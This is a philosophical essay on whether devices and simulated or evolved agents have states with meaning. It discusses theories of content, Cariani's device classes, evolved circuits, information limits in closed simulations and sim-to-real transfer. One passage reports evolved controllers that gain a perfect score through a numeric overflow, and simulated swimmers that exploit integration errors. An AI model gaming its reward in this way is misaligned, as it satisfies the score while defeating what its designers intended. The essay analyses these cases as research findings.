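A device's state can be about a thing the device is no longer in contact with, just as an astronomer who has gone blind can still think about Saturn. So the first premise of the argument has to allow for past contact, and probably for contact through other people. The computer scientist and philosopher William Rapaport makes a more radical challenge in "Semantics as Syntax" (2017), published in the American Philosophical Association's *Philosophy and Computers*, where he argues that semantics is nothing but syntax.

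Rapaport defines syntax broadly, as the properties of any set of objects and the relations among them, so even the world has a syntax. Semantics relates a set of symbols, S, to a set of their interpretations, T. The relation between a word and its object belongs to neither set alone. But if we combine the two sets into one, U = S ∪ T, the relation holds between two members of U and is therefore part of the syntax of U.

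This supports the earlier objection to the argument about simulations. Describing the creature's states and the food records as parts of one program doesn't remove any relation between them.

Manipulating symbols may not be enough for meaning, because a program can't manipulate the things its symbols stand for, such as the actual hamburgers in Rapaport's example. He therefore replaces the hamburger with an internal representative. When a person sees a hamburger, some neurons fire, and other neurons fire for the word "hamburger". The brain can then relate the two patterns syntactically. He thinks a computer could do the same if it could acquire such representatives, and he draws on the "robot reply" to Searle, which connects the program to the world through sensors.

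That explains how a word becomes linked to an image, but not what makes the image an image of a hamburger. Rapaport relies on perception for this, so his account still includes the link to the outside that the first premise requires.

Rapaport also argues, without mentioning perception, that we understand one set of symbols in terms of another, and that one perhaps in terms of a third, until we reach a set that we understand only by getting used to it. As an example, he gives the reader a list of letters and rules, and reveals only later that they are ordinary propositional logic in an odd notation. A reader could master the rules before learning this. But he points out that the same marks can stand either for logical formulas or for states of affairs, and the reader could not learn which from practising the rules. Getting used to symbols may be a genuine kind of understanding, particularly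 in mathematics, but it does not determine what they refer to.

### A sensor that cannot find out it is wrong

Even if meaning requires some link to the outside, a sensor may not be enough to provide it. In *Representational Content in Humans and Machines*, the psychologist and philosopher Mark Bickhard starts from Morse code, where three dots stand for the letter S and get their content from that letter. A code can get its content from another code, but this can't go on forever, so some representation must have content that doesn't come from another representation.

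Sensors seem to provide that starting point, because their states correspond to things in the world. Bickhard replies that "correspondences are cheap", since every regularity in nature provides them. His example is a frog that flicks its tongue at a fly. A scientist may find that certain patterns in the frog's brain correspond to patterns of light, and say that the brain patterns encode the light patterns. But only the scientist knows about this correspondence, so it cannot be what gives the frog's states content for the frog.

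This objection applies to thermostat A and the robot as much as to the simulated creature. Cariani could accept it, because his thin semantics requires only that a state be related to the world, not that the device know about the relation. Bickhard has the stronger requirement that the content exist for the system itself.

His alternative, interactivism, treats a representation as an indication of what would happen if the system acted in a certain way. The indication can be false, and the system itself must be able to detect when it is. Suppose the programmer adds five poison records that smell exactly like food but drain 20 units of energy. The creature enters its "food near" state, walks up to the poison and loses energy. We can see the mistake, but nothing in the creature registers it. Now suppose the creature also predicts that its energy will rise, compares that prediction with the result,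 and avoids strong smells for a while if the prediction was wrong. It can then detect the error without access to the programmer's labels.

*Epistemic Autonomy in Models of Living Systems* (Prem, 1997) describes a similar ability, "epistemic autonomy", which is a system's own ability to decide whether its measurements are valid. Prem regards this as a difficult problem for artificial systems. The creature's check is a very modest version of this ability, and an engineer could add the same check to the robot by making it confirm that its battery is charging. Detecting errors therefore doesn't require a physical body. But we still need to explain why a mismatch between two stored numbers is an error for the creature, rather than just an event that the programmer calls an error.

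### Building the sensor and depending on it

Pattee counts a physical interaction as a measurement only if an organization "constructs the measuring device" and uses the results to survive. He presents this as an objective criterion in a 1996 statement quoted in the biologist Jesper Hoffmeyer's *Life and Reference* (2001). The requirement is the observer's side of semantic closure, the circular arrangement in which a cell's genes describe the proteins that read them. Pattee says that a cell is the simplest natural observer and that an enzyme by itself is not one.

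A gut bacterium meets both conditions. Hoffmeyer describes how *E. coli* detects nutrients when their molecules bind to receptors on its surface, and uses this to control its flagella, the threads that propel it. The bacterium builds the receptors itself from instructions in its DNA. Thermostat A meets neither condition, since a factory made its strip and the thermostat's existence doesn't depend on what the strip does. The robot may need to find the dock to recharge its battery, but it did not build its infrared sensor.

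The creature does better than the robot on the second condition, because it will be deleted if it doesn't find food. It fails the first, because the program supplies its smell value. But a simulation could include construction too. *Semantic closure demonstrated by the evolution of a universal constructor architecture* (Clark, Hickinbotham and Stepney, 2017) describes an artificial chemistry in which machines copy an abstract description of themselves and build the machines it encodes. Clark and colleagues take this to demonstrate semantic closure. To meet Pattee's criterion for an observer, a creature made this way would also have to build a sensor and use it to find food, which the wording of the criterion allows. Pattee might object that the machines only rewrite symbols rather than build anything, but he would then need a separate argument against simulation, because semantic closure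 alone does not exclude it.

Hoffmeyer adds that reference requires a difference between inside and outside, which a cell's membrane provides. This would help with the earlier problem of where a device ends, because the boundary of *E. coli* doesn't depend on how a biologist describes it. The simulated creature and its food, however, are records in the same memory, and the programmer decided which record was which.

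### A body that has to keep itself going

Enactivists, who think that minds arise from the way living things maintain themselves, make survival even more central. Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, argue that a loop between sensors and motors is necessary for meaning but not sufficient. A thermostat has such a loop, but its goal comes from its designer. Adding an input called "hunger" to a robot doesn't help, because the input only affects the robot's behaviour, and an observer interprets it as hunger.

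Froese and Ziemke discuss a robot on a table that must keep moving without falling off the edge. An experimenter could add the requirement that it stay on the left half of the table. Crossing the middle would then count as a failure, although it would make no difference to the robot. They argue that to have goals of its own, a system must continually produce and maintain itself as an individual, which they call constitutive autonomy. It must also regulate its interactions with its surroundings to stay within the limits of survival, which they call adaptivity. A bacterium soon ceases to be a bacterium if all its processes stop, whereas a robot remains the same robot when someone switches it off.

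The creature's apparent danger comes from a line of code that deletes it when it runs out of energy. Without that line, a creature with no energy could remain in memory forever. A starving bacterium, by contrast, falls apart because it can no longer repair itself. Using evolution to produce the creatures doesn't remove the dependence on a designer. Froese and Ziemke point out that an evolutionary algorithm needs individuals to select from, and that a designer has to specify what counts as one.

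A more elaborate program might simulate a cell that repairs its own membrane and breaks up when the repairs stop. Froese and Ziemke say it is contentious whether a simulation of a self-maintaining system could itself be self-maintaining. They prefer to treat simulations as tools for exploring theories. They firmly deny that ordinary robots have a perspective of their own, but leave open whether some simulated system could.

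Because building a robot with a metabolism is difficult, some enactivists have looked for a substitute. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, consider patterns of sensing and moving that sustain themselves, roughly as a habit strengthens with use. They also discuss a simulated bacterium that learns to move towards nutrients, and argue that the mathematics behind it might model this kind of autonomy. But they acknowledge that a simpler version of the same mathematics describes swinging pendulums. A description that fits both the bacterium and a pendulum can't by itself show that a system has goals.

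The main difficulty with the enactivist requirement is that it may concern what matters to a system rather than what the system's states are about. Kiverstein and colleagues explicitly identify meaning with relevance to an agent's needs. Food is relevant to a hungry bacterium in a way that the dock isn't relevant to a robot. But a ship's depth gauge can be about the depth of the water even though the gauge has no needs. Froese and Ziemke also concede that their link between metabolism and a meaningful perspective isn't logically necessary, and ask readers to judge it by the coherence of the resulting theory. Self-maintenance may explain why something matters to a system without being necessary for the thin semantics of Pattee and Cariani.

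### Rosen's claim that computers cannot fully model organisms

If meaning did require a living body, a proof that no computer can fully simulate an organism would be important. Rosen claimed to have one in his 1991 book *Life Itself*, and Chu and Ho (2007) set out its main steps in *Computational Realizations of Living Systems*. Rosen defines a class of systems called mechanisms, which includes Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. He then diagrams a minimal organism in which other processes within the organism produce and repair each component. He calls this property closure with respect to efficient causation. Finally, he argues that no mechanism can have this property, so a computer can at best partially model an organism.

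The proof relies on two assumptions that Rosen makes about mechanisms. The first is that, for a mechanism, analysis is synthesis in reverse. An analytic model sorts the system's states by what some meter shows, as "food near" sorts the 100 squares into those within three squares of food and the rest. A synthetic model builds up a description from parts. The second assumption is that every mechanism has a largest model, which contains everything anyone could know about it, including what a diagram of its organization would show.

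Chu and Ho reject both assumptions. They argue that for finite systems, analysis and the reverse of synthesis are never equivalent, and that diagrams of organization cannot be extracted from the supposedly largest model. Their argument undermines Rosen's proof but does not show that his conclusion is false. In 2007, they saw no convincing example of a living system in a computer, and no hard argument that there could never be one.

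Even if Rosen's conclusion were true, it would not settle the question about the creature. A partial model of a bacterium might still include the part that responds to nutrients. And like the creature, a robot with a computer for a brain is not an organism in Rosen's sense.

### A reliable signal

Informational theories of content require much less. The philosopher Fred Dretske developed the best-known version in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). A signal r carries the information that something is the case, F, if

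P(F | r) = 1

and the probability of F would have been less than 1 without the signal, given what the receiver already knew. The creature meets this condition easily. Before the programmer adds any poison, 35 of the 100 squares are within three squares of food. If the creature is equally likely to be on any square, the probability that food is that close is 0.35. Once it enters "food near", the probability is 1.

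Simulations suit this theory well because a programmed regularity can hold without exception. Sunlight also contains infrared light, so the robot may sometimes mistake a bright window for its dock. If 3 in every 100 dock signals come from a window, the probability that the dock is there given the signal is only 0.97, and the signal does not carry that information unless we hold fixed conditions such as closed curtains. Thermostat B's "too cold" carries information about its stored room number, just as A's carries information about the air while the strip works.

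The condition is too strict to explain mistakes. Suppose the programmer adds five poison records with the same smell as food, each at least seven squares from any other record. The "food near" state is now as likely to occur near poison as near food, so it carries only the information that food or poison is near. If that is what the state means, the creature isn't mistaken when it approaches the poison. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because the content becomes an "or" statement whenever a mistake becomes possible.

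Dretske later dealt with this in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) by adding function. He says that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, even when it fails to indicate it. A fuel gauge has such a function because people gave it one. A state gets a function of its own when a system learns to use it to control behaviour because of what it indicates. The creature does not learn in this sense, because its rule never changes during its life. But its ancestors' successes explain why it has the rule.

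### Is selection inside a computer real selection?

The philosopher Ruth Millikan bases content on that kind of history. Her theory, from *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), is the leading form of teleosemantics, which explains content in terms of biological function. A heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise, because pumping blood is what helped earlier hearts to be reproduced. To find out what a state is about, we ask what conditions allowed the part of the organism that uses it to do its job in the past.

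In the creature, the routine for moving towards the stronger smell uses the state "food near". This routine spread because it led earlier creatures to food, so the state is about food, and the creature is wrong when it approaches newly added poison. Millikan's theory also explains why thermostat C seemed to make a mistake after its year of controlling a physical room. An engineer had installed it for that job, so it failed at the job when she replaced its thermometer with a computer. However, its function comes from her purposes rather than from a history of selection.

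If content depends on history, two creatures with identical code can differ in content. Suppose another programmer, who has never seen the evolved creatures, happens to write the same code. Her creature would move in the same way, but "food near" would have no evolved function and so no content of the same kind. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined a similar case, in which lightning strikes a swamp and happens to create an exact double of him. Many people find it hard to believe that the double would have no thoughts, as a history requirement would imply.

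On Millikan's theory, the creature has content only if its ancestors really underwent selection. Someone might deny that they did, arguing that the program only simulates evolution. In *Models, simulations, instantiations, and evidence*, the philosopher Robert Pennock (2007) uses cases from digital evolution to ask what distinguishes a simulation of something from another instance of it.

It helps to compare the creature's program with a purely numerical model of selection. Let p be the fraction of a population that carries a useful gene, and let s be the advantage the gene gives. For organisms that simply copy themselves, the fraction in the next generation is

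p′ = p(1 + s) / (1 + ps)

If p is 0.1 and s is also 0.1, then p′ is about 0.109. The computer has calculated what selection would do without copying any genes, so this is clearly only a model. In the creature's program, the computer copies stored rules with small changes, and some rules become more common because of what they do. That program has variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction, whether or not anyone calls the records creatures. Selection is therefore more like addition than heat, because a computer can carry it out as well as represent it.

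The selection is real even though the programmer decided that food would lead to copying. Dog breeders decide which dogs will have puppies, and their selection changes real dogs. If the programmer's role still seems too large, we can let the creatures do their own copying. Digital organisms in Avida, a widely used research program, contain instructions for copying their own code line by line (*introduction to digital evolution*, an online guide). A mutation can destroy this ability. TeachEngineering's *Introduction to Digital Evolution Handout Answers*, a classroom resource, repeats a description of Avida as "an instance of evolution in a modeled environment". That description seems right for the creature's program too, although a classroom handout is weak authority for it.

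However, selection can only give the creature's state content about things that affected its ancestors. Those ancestors were copied because they reached certain stored records, not anything edible. On this theory, the state labelled "food near" therefore has genuine content, but it is about those records, which a virtual realist would call virtual food, rather than the edible food that the label suggests.

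### The theories compared

The table applies the theories to the devices as described, without the suggested additions. The first row uses the repaired version of the argument, which adds Harnad's requirement of causal contact with something that really has the property in question.

| Theory | Thermostat A | Thermostat B | Simulated creature | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal contact with the property | Yes: air moves the strip | Not about temperature: its room has none | Not about food: there is nothing edible | Yes: infrared light reaches its sensor |
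| Rapaport's semantics as syntax | No: it has no words to relate to things | No: same reason | No: same reason | No: same reason |
| Bickhard's interactivism | No: it cannot detect its errors | No: same reason | No: it does not check its predictions | No: it does not check its predictions |
| Pattee's semantic closure | No: a factory made the strip | No: a programmer wrote it | No: the program supplies its sense of smell | No: a factory made the sensor |
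| Enactivism | No: its goal is its owner's | No: its goal is its programmer's | No: the program keeps it in existence | No: it exists even when switched off |
| Dretske's information | Yes: while the strip works | Yes, about a stored number | Yes, about stored food records | Yes: if nothing else gives off infrared |
| Millikan's teleosemantics | Only a function from its maker | Only a function from its programmer | Yes, about stored food records | Only a function from its engineer |

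Bickhard, Pattee and the enactivists all set conditions that the creature fails, but the robot fails them too. If the creature's rule were put into a wheeled machine with a chemical sensor, the machine still wouldn't check its predictions, build its own sensor or maintain itself. The creature fails because it lacks these abilities, not because it is simulated. On Millikan's theory, it has a better claim than the robot to content of its own. Only the requirement of causal contact favours the robot for being physical, and it rules out the creature's having content about food but not about the stored records.

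## What can a learning system inside a simulation not learn to detect?

The creatures on the ring evolved a good rule for responding to smells, but the programmer had given them their sense of smell. For a creature to sense anything else, it seems the programmer will have to write another sensor. Cariani classifies devices by whether they learn to use their given senses better or acquire new ones.

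### Cariani's classes of device

A fixed device never changes its rule. Thermostat A is a fixed device because its strip closes the contact at the same temperature every winter. An adaptive computational device changes its responses with experience but keeps its original sensors and effectors (the parts that act on its surroundings). In the abstract of *The functional organization of self-constructing observer-actors*, Cariani places "virtually all trainable machines" in this class.

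*Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* (Bird, Layzell and colleagues, 2003) gives the example of the Khepera, a small research robot with eight infrared sensors, eight light sensors and two wheels. One Khepera with a gripper learned to use size alone to distinguish objects it could lift from objects that were too heavy. This works where an object's size predicts its weight. The robot had no weight sensor and did not gain one by learning.

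A device of the third class builds or alters its own sensors or effectors, which changes what its internal states depend on. Cariani (1998) describes four ways a device could do this with sensors. It could build an instrument and put it in front of an existing sensor, as a person does with a telescope. It could use its movements to get new information from existing sensors, as a child does by poking an object. It could grow a new sensor, as the immune system does when it makes new antibodies and multiplies those that bind best to an invader. Or it could carry a continuous copy of its surroundings inside itself, as the nerves of the ear carry the timing of a sound, and form new detectors for patterns in that copy. Cariani also describes a fourth class, in which the device can rebuild all its hardware, including the part that links sensing to action.

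Cariani says that a device that chooses its own kinds of observation has a degree of "epistemic autonomy" from its designer. Prem used the same term for a system's ability to judge whether its measurements are valid. Cariani is more concerned with what the designer has to foresee. If the designer leaves out a feature that the task requires, he writes, "no amount of computation" on the other features can correct the problem.

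Cariani was writing about trainable classifiers in general, but Bird and Layzell (2002) apply the point to simulations in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*. An experimenter who simulates a sensor must specify how each stimulus changes it. She also simulates only the parts of the environment she thinks are relevant, because the program would otherwise be too slow to run. A simulated learner can therefore combine its existing variables in new ways, but Bird and Layzell think it is practically impossible for it to gain a new kind of observation.

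### What computation can add

Information theory gives an exact version of this claim. Let Y be what the device needs to know, and let X be everything it has to go on, including any past readings it remembers. H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y in bits, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains once X is known. The difference between them is the mutual information:

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

For the working thermostat contact, knowing the air temperature removed the whole bit of uncertainty about the next state, so the mutual information was one bit. The data-processing inequality says that for any function f,

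I(Y; f(X)) ≤ I(Y; X)

This is true because anyone who knows X can work out f(X), so someone who knows only f(X) cannot know more about Y than someone who knows X. Adding random numbers does not help either, provided they are unrelated to Y.

No function f can tell apart two new cases in which X is the same, however complicated f is and even if it comes from training on millions of examples. The examples do show how X and Y go together, and a device can use that information to find a better f.

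In the ring with five food records and five poison records, all ten smell the same. When the creature smells a record, food and poison are equally likely, so H(Y) is one bit. The smell removes none of that uncertainty, so I(Y; X) is 0, and therefore I(Y; f(X)) is 0 for every f. A larger brain or a million more generations of evolution would not help. To tell food from poison, the creature needs another measurement, such as a sensor that reads the record's energy value.

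Now suppose each record may also have a stripe, a spot or both, and the creature can sense both marks. Food has exactly one of the marks, while poison has both or neither, a pattern logicians call exclusive-or. In the table, 1 means a mark is present, and the last column is the product of the two marks' values after subtracting one half from each.

| Stripe | Spot | Record | Product of centred marks |
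|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Poison | +¼ |
| 0 | 1 | Food | −¼ |
| 1 | 0 | Food | −¼ |
| 1 | 1 | Poison | +¼ |

If the four combinations are equally common, neither mark alone helps the creature distinguish food from poison, since half the striped records are food and half are poison. The two marks together determine which a record is, so the mutual information between the pair of marks and the food-or-poison outcome is one bit.

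A simple learner might still fail. Suppose it can only give the stripe a weight a and the spot a weight b, add up the weights of the marks it finds, and approach if the total is above a threshold c. To approach both kinds of food it needs a > c and b > c, so a + b > 2c. To avoid both kinds of poison it needs 0 ≤ c and a + b ≤ c, so a + b ≤ 2c. No choice of a, b and c satisfies both. (Approaching when the total is below the threshold leads to the same contradiction.) On a graph of stripe against spot, no straight line separates food from poison. But a learner that can also multiply the centred marks can solve the problem by checking whether the product is negative. It computes the product from marks it could already sense, so it needs no new measurement.

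Cariani illustrates the value of a new feature with a picture that could show either case. As and Bs are plotted on two features, and no straight line separates them. When he adds a third feature, whether each letter is plain or outlined, a flat surface can separate them. He writes in the caption that an added feature may help with a space that is "hard-to-partition or totally unpartitionable". The marks are hard to partition with the existing sensors, but the smells are impossible to partition without a new one. In both cases the graph gains a dimension, so counting dimensions does not show whether the device has gained information.

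The caption's further claim that another independent feature always increases the information available for classification is too strong. A coin toss, for example, is independent of both marks but carries no information about poison.

### An ear, a chip and a radio

Cariani's main example of a device that grew its own sensor is one that the British cybernetician Gordon Pask built in the 1950s, which Bird and Di Paolo (2008) describe in *Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines*. Pask put small platinum electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution and connected them to a limited supply of current. Threads of iron grew between the electrodes where the most current flowed. Because a thread conducts better than the solution, it attracted more current and kept growing, while threads without current dissolved. As a reward, Pask increased the current supply, which allowed more growth but did not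 specify its shape.

One night in 1956 or 1957, Pask and the cybernetician Stafford Beer tested whether the threads could come to respond to sound. The dish had no microphone, but vibrations could disturb the liquid and the threads in it. Beer recalled that they used traffic noise from Baker Street, and that Pask watched the dish and announced, "It's growing an ear." Pask later grew a network that responded to a 50-hertz tone and then learned to distinguish it from a 100-hertz tone. According to Bird and colleagues, the training took about half a day. Pask also grew networks that detected magnetism and differences in acidity.

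Beer told the story of that night more than forty years later and could not remember exactly how they had rewarded the dish, so his account is poor evidence about the details. But if the experiments went as reported, the dish belongs in Cariani's third class, because Pask decided that it should respond to sound but did not design the structure that responded to it.

Adrian Thompson used a genetic algorithm to design a circuit on a field-programmable gate array, a physical chip that software can rewire by changing the bits in its memory. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) reports that the circuit used a corner of 10 by 10 cells, configured by 1,800 bits. It had to output one voltage for a 1-kilohertz tone and another for a 10-kilohertz tone. It had no clock, and a signal crossed each cell in a few nanoseconds, about a hundred thousand times faster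 than the tones repeat.

Thompson started with 50 random circuits. He tested each one on the chip with five half-second bursts of each tone, and the algorithm bred the next 50 mainly from the better ones. After 220 generations the best circuit did little more than copy its input. By generation 3,500 its output looked right on an oscilloscope, apart from rare spikes, which had disappeared by about generation 4,100. The whole run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

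He then fixed cells at constant values, one after another, to see which mattered. Some cells affected performance even though no chain of connections led from them to the output. Thompson suggests they acted through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling. A simulation of the chip as a set of ideal logic gates would have left out both.

This is a new use of the chip's physics, but it doesn't seem to be a new sense. Thompson had chosen the input before the experiment began, and the voltage at that input fully determined the tone's frequency. A designer with a clock could have calculated it by timing the cycles. In terms of the data-processing inequality, the chip's task was like the one with the stripe and the spot, because the information was already in X and the algorithm found a way to extract it.

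The circuit that Bird and Layzell call an evolved radio is a better case. Paul Layzell wanted to make an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady alternating signal, without using capacitors. The target frequency was 25 kilohertz. He built a board with ten transistors that a computer could connect through about 1,500 switches, and he used a genetic algorithm to search for good connections. Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1 per cent of the target frequency.

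Because random networks of transistors almost never oscillate, Layzell also gave credit for any strong output, even noise. Some circuits scored well without being stable oscillators. Bird and Layzell conclude that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, and that the signals stayed steady enough during each two-millisecond test to earn a good score. The copper tracks on the board served as an aerial, and an open switch gave the circuit the very high input resistance that such weak signals require. The output voltage of many of these circuits rose when someone brought a hand near.

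Nobody had given the circuits a radio input. Their output had come to depend on something outside the board that Layzell had not considered, and the algorithm kept them because of this dependence. They had new semantics in Cariani's thin sense. But they were useless as oscillators and would have lost their signal if someone had switched off the computers. Other circuits on the same board worked only while an oscilloscope was attached, and some stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

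Simulating the board would probably not have produced any of this. When the researchers simulated evolved oscillators with all the stray capacitance they expected in the physical circuit, the simulations did not oscillate.

### A sensor that evolved in a simulator

The word "sensor" can easily hide the difference between Cariani's classes, as a more recent study shows. *Metasensor* (Braccini, 2025) proposes an extra layer between a robot and its surroundings that takes its own readings and feeds signals to the robot's existing sensors, leaving the robot's program unchanged. Braccini presents his test as a first example of sensor evolution in a robotic system, but the robot, the layer and the arena existed only in the simulation program NetLogo.

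The simulated robot steers away from light, and Braccini wanted it to stay out of red areas covering about a third of the arena. He placed the metasensor on top of the robot and gave the metasensor four ground sensors that detect red. A neural network with five hidden units turned the ground sensors' readings into artificial light for the robot's two light sensors, so that the robot would turn away from red. A genetic algorithm with a population of 100 adjusted the network's weights over 100 generations.

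Braccini repeated this 30 times and tested the best network from each run for 1,000 steps. The median robot spent 53.5 steps in the red areas, whereas one that wandered evenly over the arena would spend about 333. A version with rules he wrote by hand averaged 77.9 steps there over ten simulations.

The method works in that arena. Braccini calls the combined system semantically adaptive, which is reasonable if we count only the original robot as the device. Its light readings used to depend on a lamp and now also depend on red ground, just as a Geiger counter makes a person's hearing depend on radiation. But Braccini supplied the metasensor's four ground sensors, and evolution only found weights for combining their readings. In Cariani's classification, the robot and metasensor together are therefore an adaptive computational device. Braccini suggests that physical hardware would make it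 possible to investigate whether a metasensor can do more than form new combinations.

### Variables that nobody meant to supply

The evidence so far favours Bird and Layzell, but they assume that an experimenter who writes a simulation fixes what a learner can find in it. Programmers often do not know everything they have written. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) collects cases in which evolved programs succeeded in ways that surprised the researchers who had set the task.

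In one experiment, an algorithm evolved controllers to brake simulated aircraft landing on a carrier, using as little force as possible. Some controllers applied a force so great that the number did not fit in the memory set aside for it, and the program recorded it as zero, which earned a perfect score. In another, the computer scientist Karl Sims evolved simulated swimmers. His program calculated movement in small time steps, and its errors grew when a body part moved very fast. Some swimmers twitched small body parts rapidly, and the accumulated errors drove them through the water at impossible speeds.

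Both are cases of unintended control, since the programs found new ways to act. The same kind of error can also give a program an unintended observation. Suppose the programmer calculates the smell of food as 10 minus the distance, but calculates the smell of poison by adding 0.1 a hundred times and then subtracting the distance. The two formulas are mathematically equal, but an ordinary computer cannot store 0.1 exactly, so the hundred additions come to 9.99999999999998. The smell of poison is then always slightly less than a whole number, while the smell of food is always a whole number.

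Smell carries one full bit of information about poison, although the programmer believes it carries none. A creature whose rule responds to the missing fraction can avoid every poison record. The data-processing inequality still holds, but the programmer was mistaken about X.

A creature can also change X by acting. If it can take a small bite that moves its energy up or down by one unit, it can test for poison using only an energy reading it already had. This is Cariani's active measurement. The programmer may have added small bites for another reason, such as letting two creatures share a meal.

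Something similar happened on a larger scale when researchers evolved cellular automata to find whether most cells in a row were "on" or "off". Rocha (1998), in *Syntactic Autonomy*, explains that most of the evolved rules simply expanded large blocks of "on" or "off" cells, which uses only local information. Only a few runs found rules with moving boundaries. These boundaries acted as signals that the researchers had not designed. They combined in regular ways when they met and let cells depend on distant parts of the row.

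Cariani could call all of this recombination, since the cells still have two states and the creature still has a smell value. In 2003 Bird and colleagues wrote that it was undecided and controversial whether a purely computational process can generate new basic elements. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an element, and we can avoid that part by asking what information is available.

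### The limit set by the simulator's state

Let S₀ be the complete starting state of a closed simulation, including its program, its data and the starting number for any pseudo-random generator. Everything that happens later follows from S₀, so the learner's state L at any later time is a function of it. For any fact W about the world outside,

I(W; L) ≤ I(W; S₀)

Whatever the learner computes, builds or discovers, it cannot have more information about the outside world than the simulation's initial state, S₀, contained. This limit holds whatever the designer intended. For example, if today's humidity in a physical greenhouse is independent of S₀, no learner in the simulation can detect it.

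S₀ may contain more about the world than the programmer realizes. Suppose she simulates a greenhouse without a humidity variable but uses temperatures recorded in a physical greenhouse. Damp air warms and cools differently from dry air, so the records may contain traces of which days were damp. A learner could come to respond to those traces even though nobody had thought about humidity. But it would be responding to the humidity on the recorded days, regardless of the weather outside the simulation while it runs.

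A similar inequality applies to physical devices. Pask's dish could learn to detect only what already disturbed the liquid, the threads or the current, and radio waves were moving charges in Layzell's board before any circuit made use of them. Physical learners still have an advantage, because their surroundings keep affecting them in ways that nobody has listed. A closed simulation contains only the variables that someone has put there, even if by mistake.

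The physical computer running the simulation does have surroundings of this kind, but engineers design digital circuits so that small disturbances don't change the stored bits. The surroundings can still affect the learner if the program lets it read the computer's clock. Processors slow down when they overheat, so each step of the simulation may take longer in a hot server room, and the learner could come to detect the heat. The simulation is then no longer closed, because the clock is an input from outside.

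A learner can therefore succeed at detecting something in a simulation without having learned to detect what the programmer had in mind. The creature that uses the missing fraction to avoid poison has found a real difference between two kinds of stored record. If an engineer copied its rule into a robot with a chemical sensor, the robot would look for that fraction in the smell of physical poison, where there is no reason to expect it.

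## What happens when an agent trained in simulation is connected to the physical world?

Engineers who want to use a policy (the rule by which an agent chooses its actions) outside a simulator try to keep it from learning regularities that exist only in the simulator. They do this by building the physical world's regularities into the simulator, which requires measuring the world. Most simulators used for training robots are therefore less isolated from the world than thermostat B's room.

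The simplest method is calibration. B's programmer made up the rate at which the room loses heat. An engineer could instead take a thermometer into a physical room, turn off the heater at 20 degrees when it is 9 degrees outside, and read 18.9 a minute later. The room has lost 1.1 degrees, a tenth of the 11-degree difference, so she sets the rate to 0.1. The program is the same as before, but its 0.1 now comes from a measurement.

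She could also replace the fixed outdoor temperature with live readings from a thermometer on the outside wall, so that the simulation is no longer closed. Or she could record a physical room for a month and train a neural network to predict each reading from the previous one and the state of the heater. Roboticists call such a network a world model. It learns the pattern of heat loss from the recordings, so nobody writes an equation for it.

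In *Measurement and simulation*, Giordani and Mari (2026) distinguish two ways a simulation can relate to the world. It is reality-oriented if it represents a real system, and reality-based if measurements of that system determine the model's state. A model of a growing colony of bacteria is reality-oriented if the colony exists. It is reality-based only if someone got the starting number from the colony, for example by counting the bacteria. By this standard, B is not reality-based if the programmer types in a starting temperature of 20 instead of measuring it, even if the 0.1 was measured.

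### Do the measurements reach the agent?

In *Computer Simulation, Measurement and Data Assimilation*, Parker argues that a simulation on its own does not measure the system it represents, because running it involves physical contact only with a computer. But she thinks a simulation can be a step in a measurement. For example, a cold thermometer put into a very small cup of hot tea cools the tea, so the reading is too low. Correcting it requires calculating the tea's temperature before the thermometer went in, and in harder cases a simulation could do that calculation.

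Parker's main example is weather forecasting. Forecasters combine new observations with an earlier forecast for the same time and use the result as the starting point for the next forecast. On one day in 1985, a fault at a telecommunications centre blocked many of the observations from North Africa. The earlier forecast filled the gaps, and the resulting wind map showed a prominent vortex, which independent satellite observations confirmed. Parker calls combining forecasts with observations in this way a complex measuring practice that is still under development, mainly because nobody can yet give reliable error estimates for the results.

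Giordani and Mari agree that simulation can be part of an indirect measurement but is not itself a kind of measurement. They discuss a simplified version of how astronomers found Neptune, in which one simulates the solar system with an extra planet and adjusts guesses of its mass and orbit until the simulated Uranus moves like the observed one. This is nearly all calculation, but it would not be a measurement without the observations.

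Giordani and Mari disagree with Parker about measuring things at other times and places. Parker accepts that someone who takes the temperature of a cooling iron ball can measure what it was twenty minutes earlier, provided the law of cooling gives an accurate enough answer. Giordani and Mari would call this an estimate. They require the instrument and the object to interact in one place, since otherwise we generally can't tell whether something else has intervened. Their worry applies to B even if it starts from a measured temperature, because B cannot detect whether someone opens a window afterwards.

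In *Computer simulation and the features of novel empirical data*, Lusk (2015) accepts simulation results as empirical if the simulation starts from measurements, someone has assessed its accuracy, and the uncertainty is known. A simulation that uses no earlier measurements does not qualify. Simulation results are indirect, but he argues that most measurements in the physical sciences also involve inferences from earlier measurements, so rejecting results for being indirect would rule out most ordinary data. Counting a tree's rings, for example, gives its age only by inference.

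These arguments are about what scientists can learn from a simulation. A thermostat inside the program doesn't assess anything, but what it learns can still depend on the measurements. Suppose it finds its thresholds by trial and error in the calibrated room. If the physical room had been leakier, the engineer would have measured a higher rate, and the thermostat would probably have learned to switch the heater on sooner. Its thresholds therefore carry information about a physical room. Like the recorded greenhouse temperatures, this information is about the past. Only a live input could make the thermostat's present state depend on the air outside the program.

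### From the simulator to the robot

Sim-to-real transfer starts with training a policy in simulation, where a robot can fail thousands of times without breaking anything. At each step the policy receives an observation and outputs an action, and the simulator returns a reward, perhaps 1 if the room is between 19 and 21 degrees and 0 otherwise. A learning algorithm then adjusts the policy to increase the probability of actions that led to more reward.

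Engineers call the calibration step system identification, and they usually do it before training. One reading is too few to rely on, so the engineer records a series of temperatures w₀, w₁, w₂ and so on, along with whether the heater was on (a = 1) or off (a = 0) at each step. She then chooses the rate k that makes the squared prediction errors as small as possible in total:

Σ (wₜ₊₁ − [wₜ − k(wₜ − 9) + 2aₜ])²

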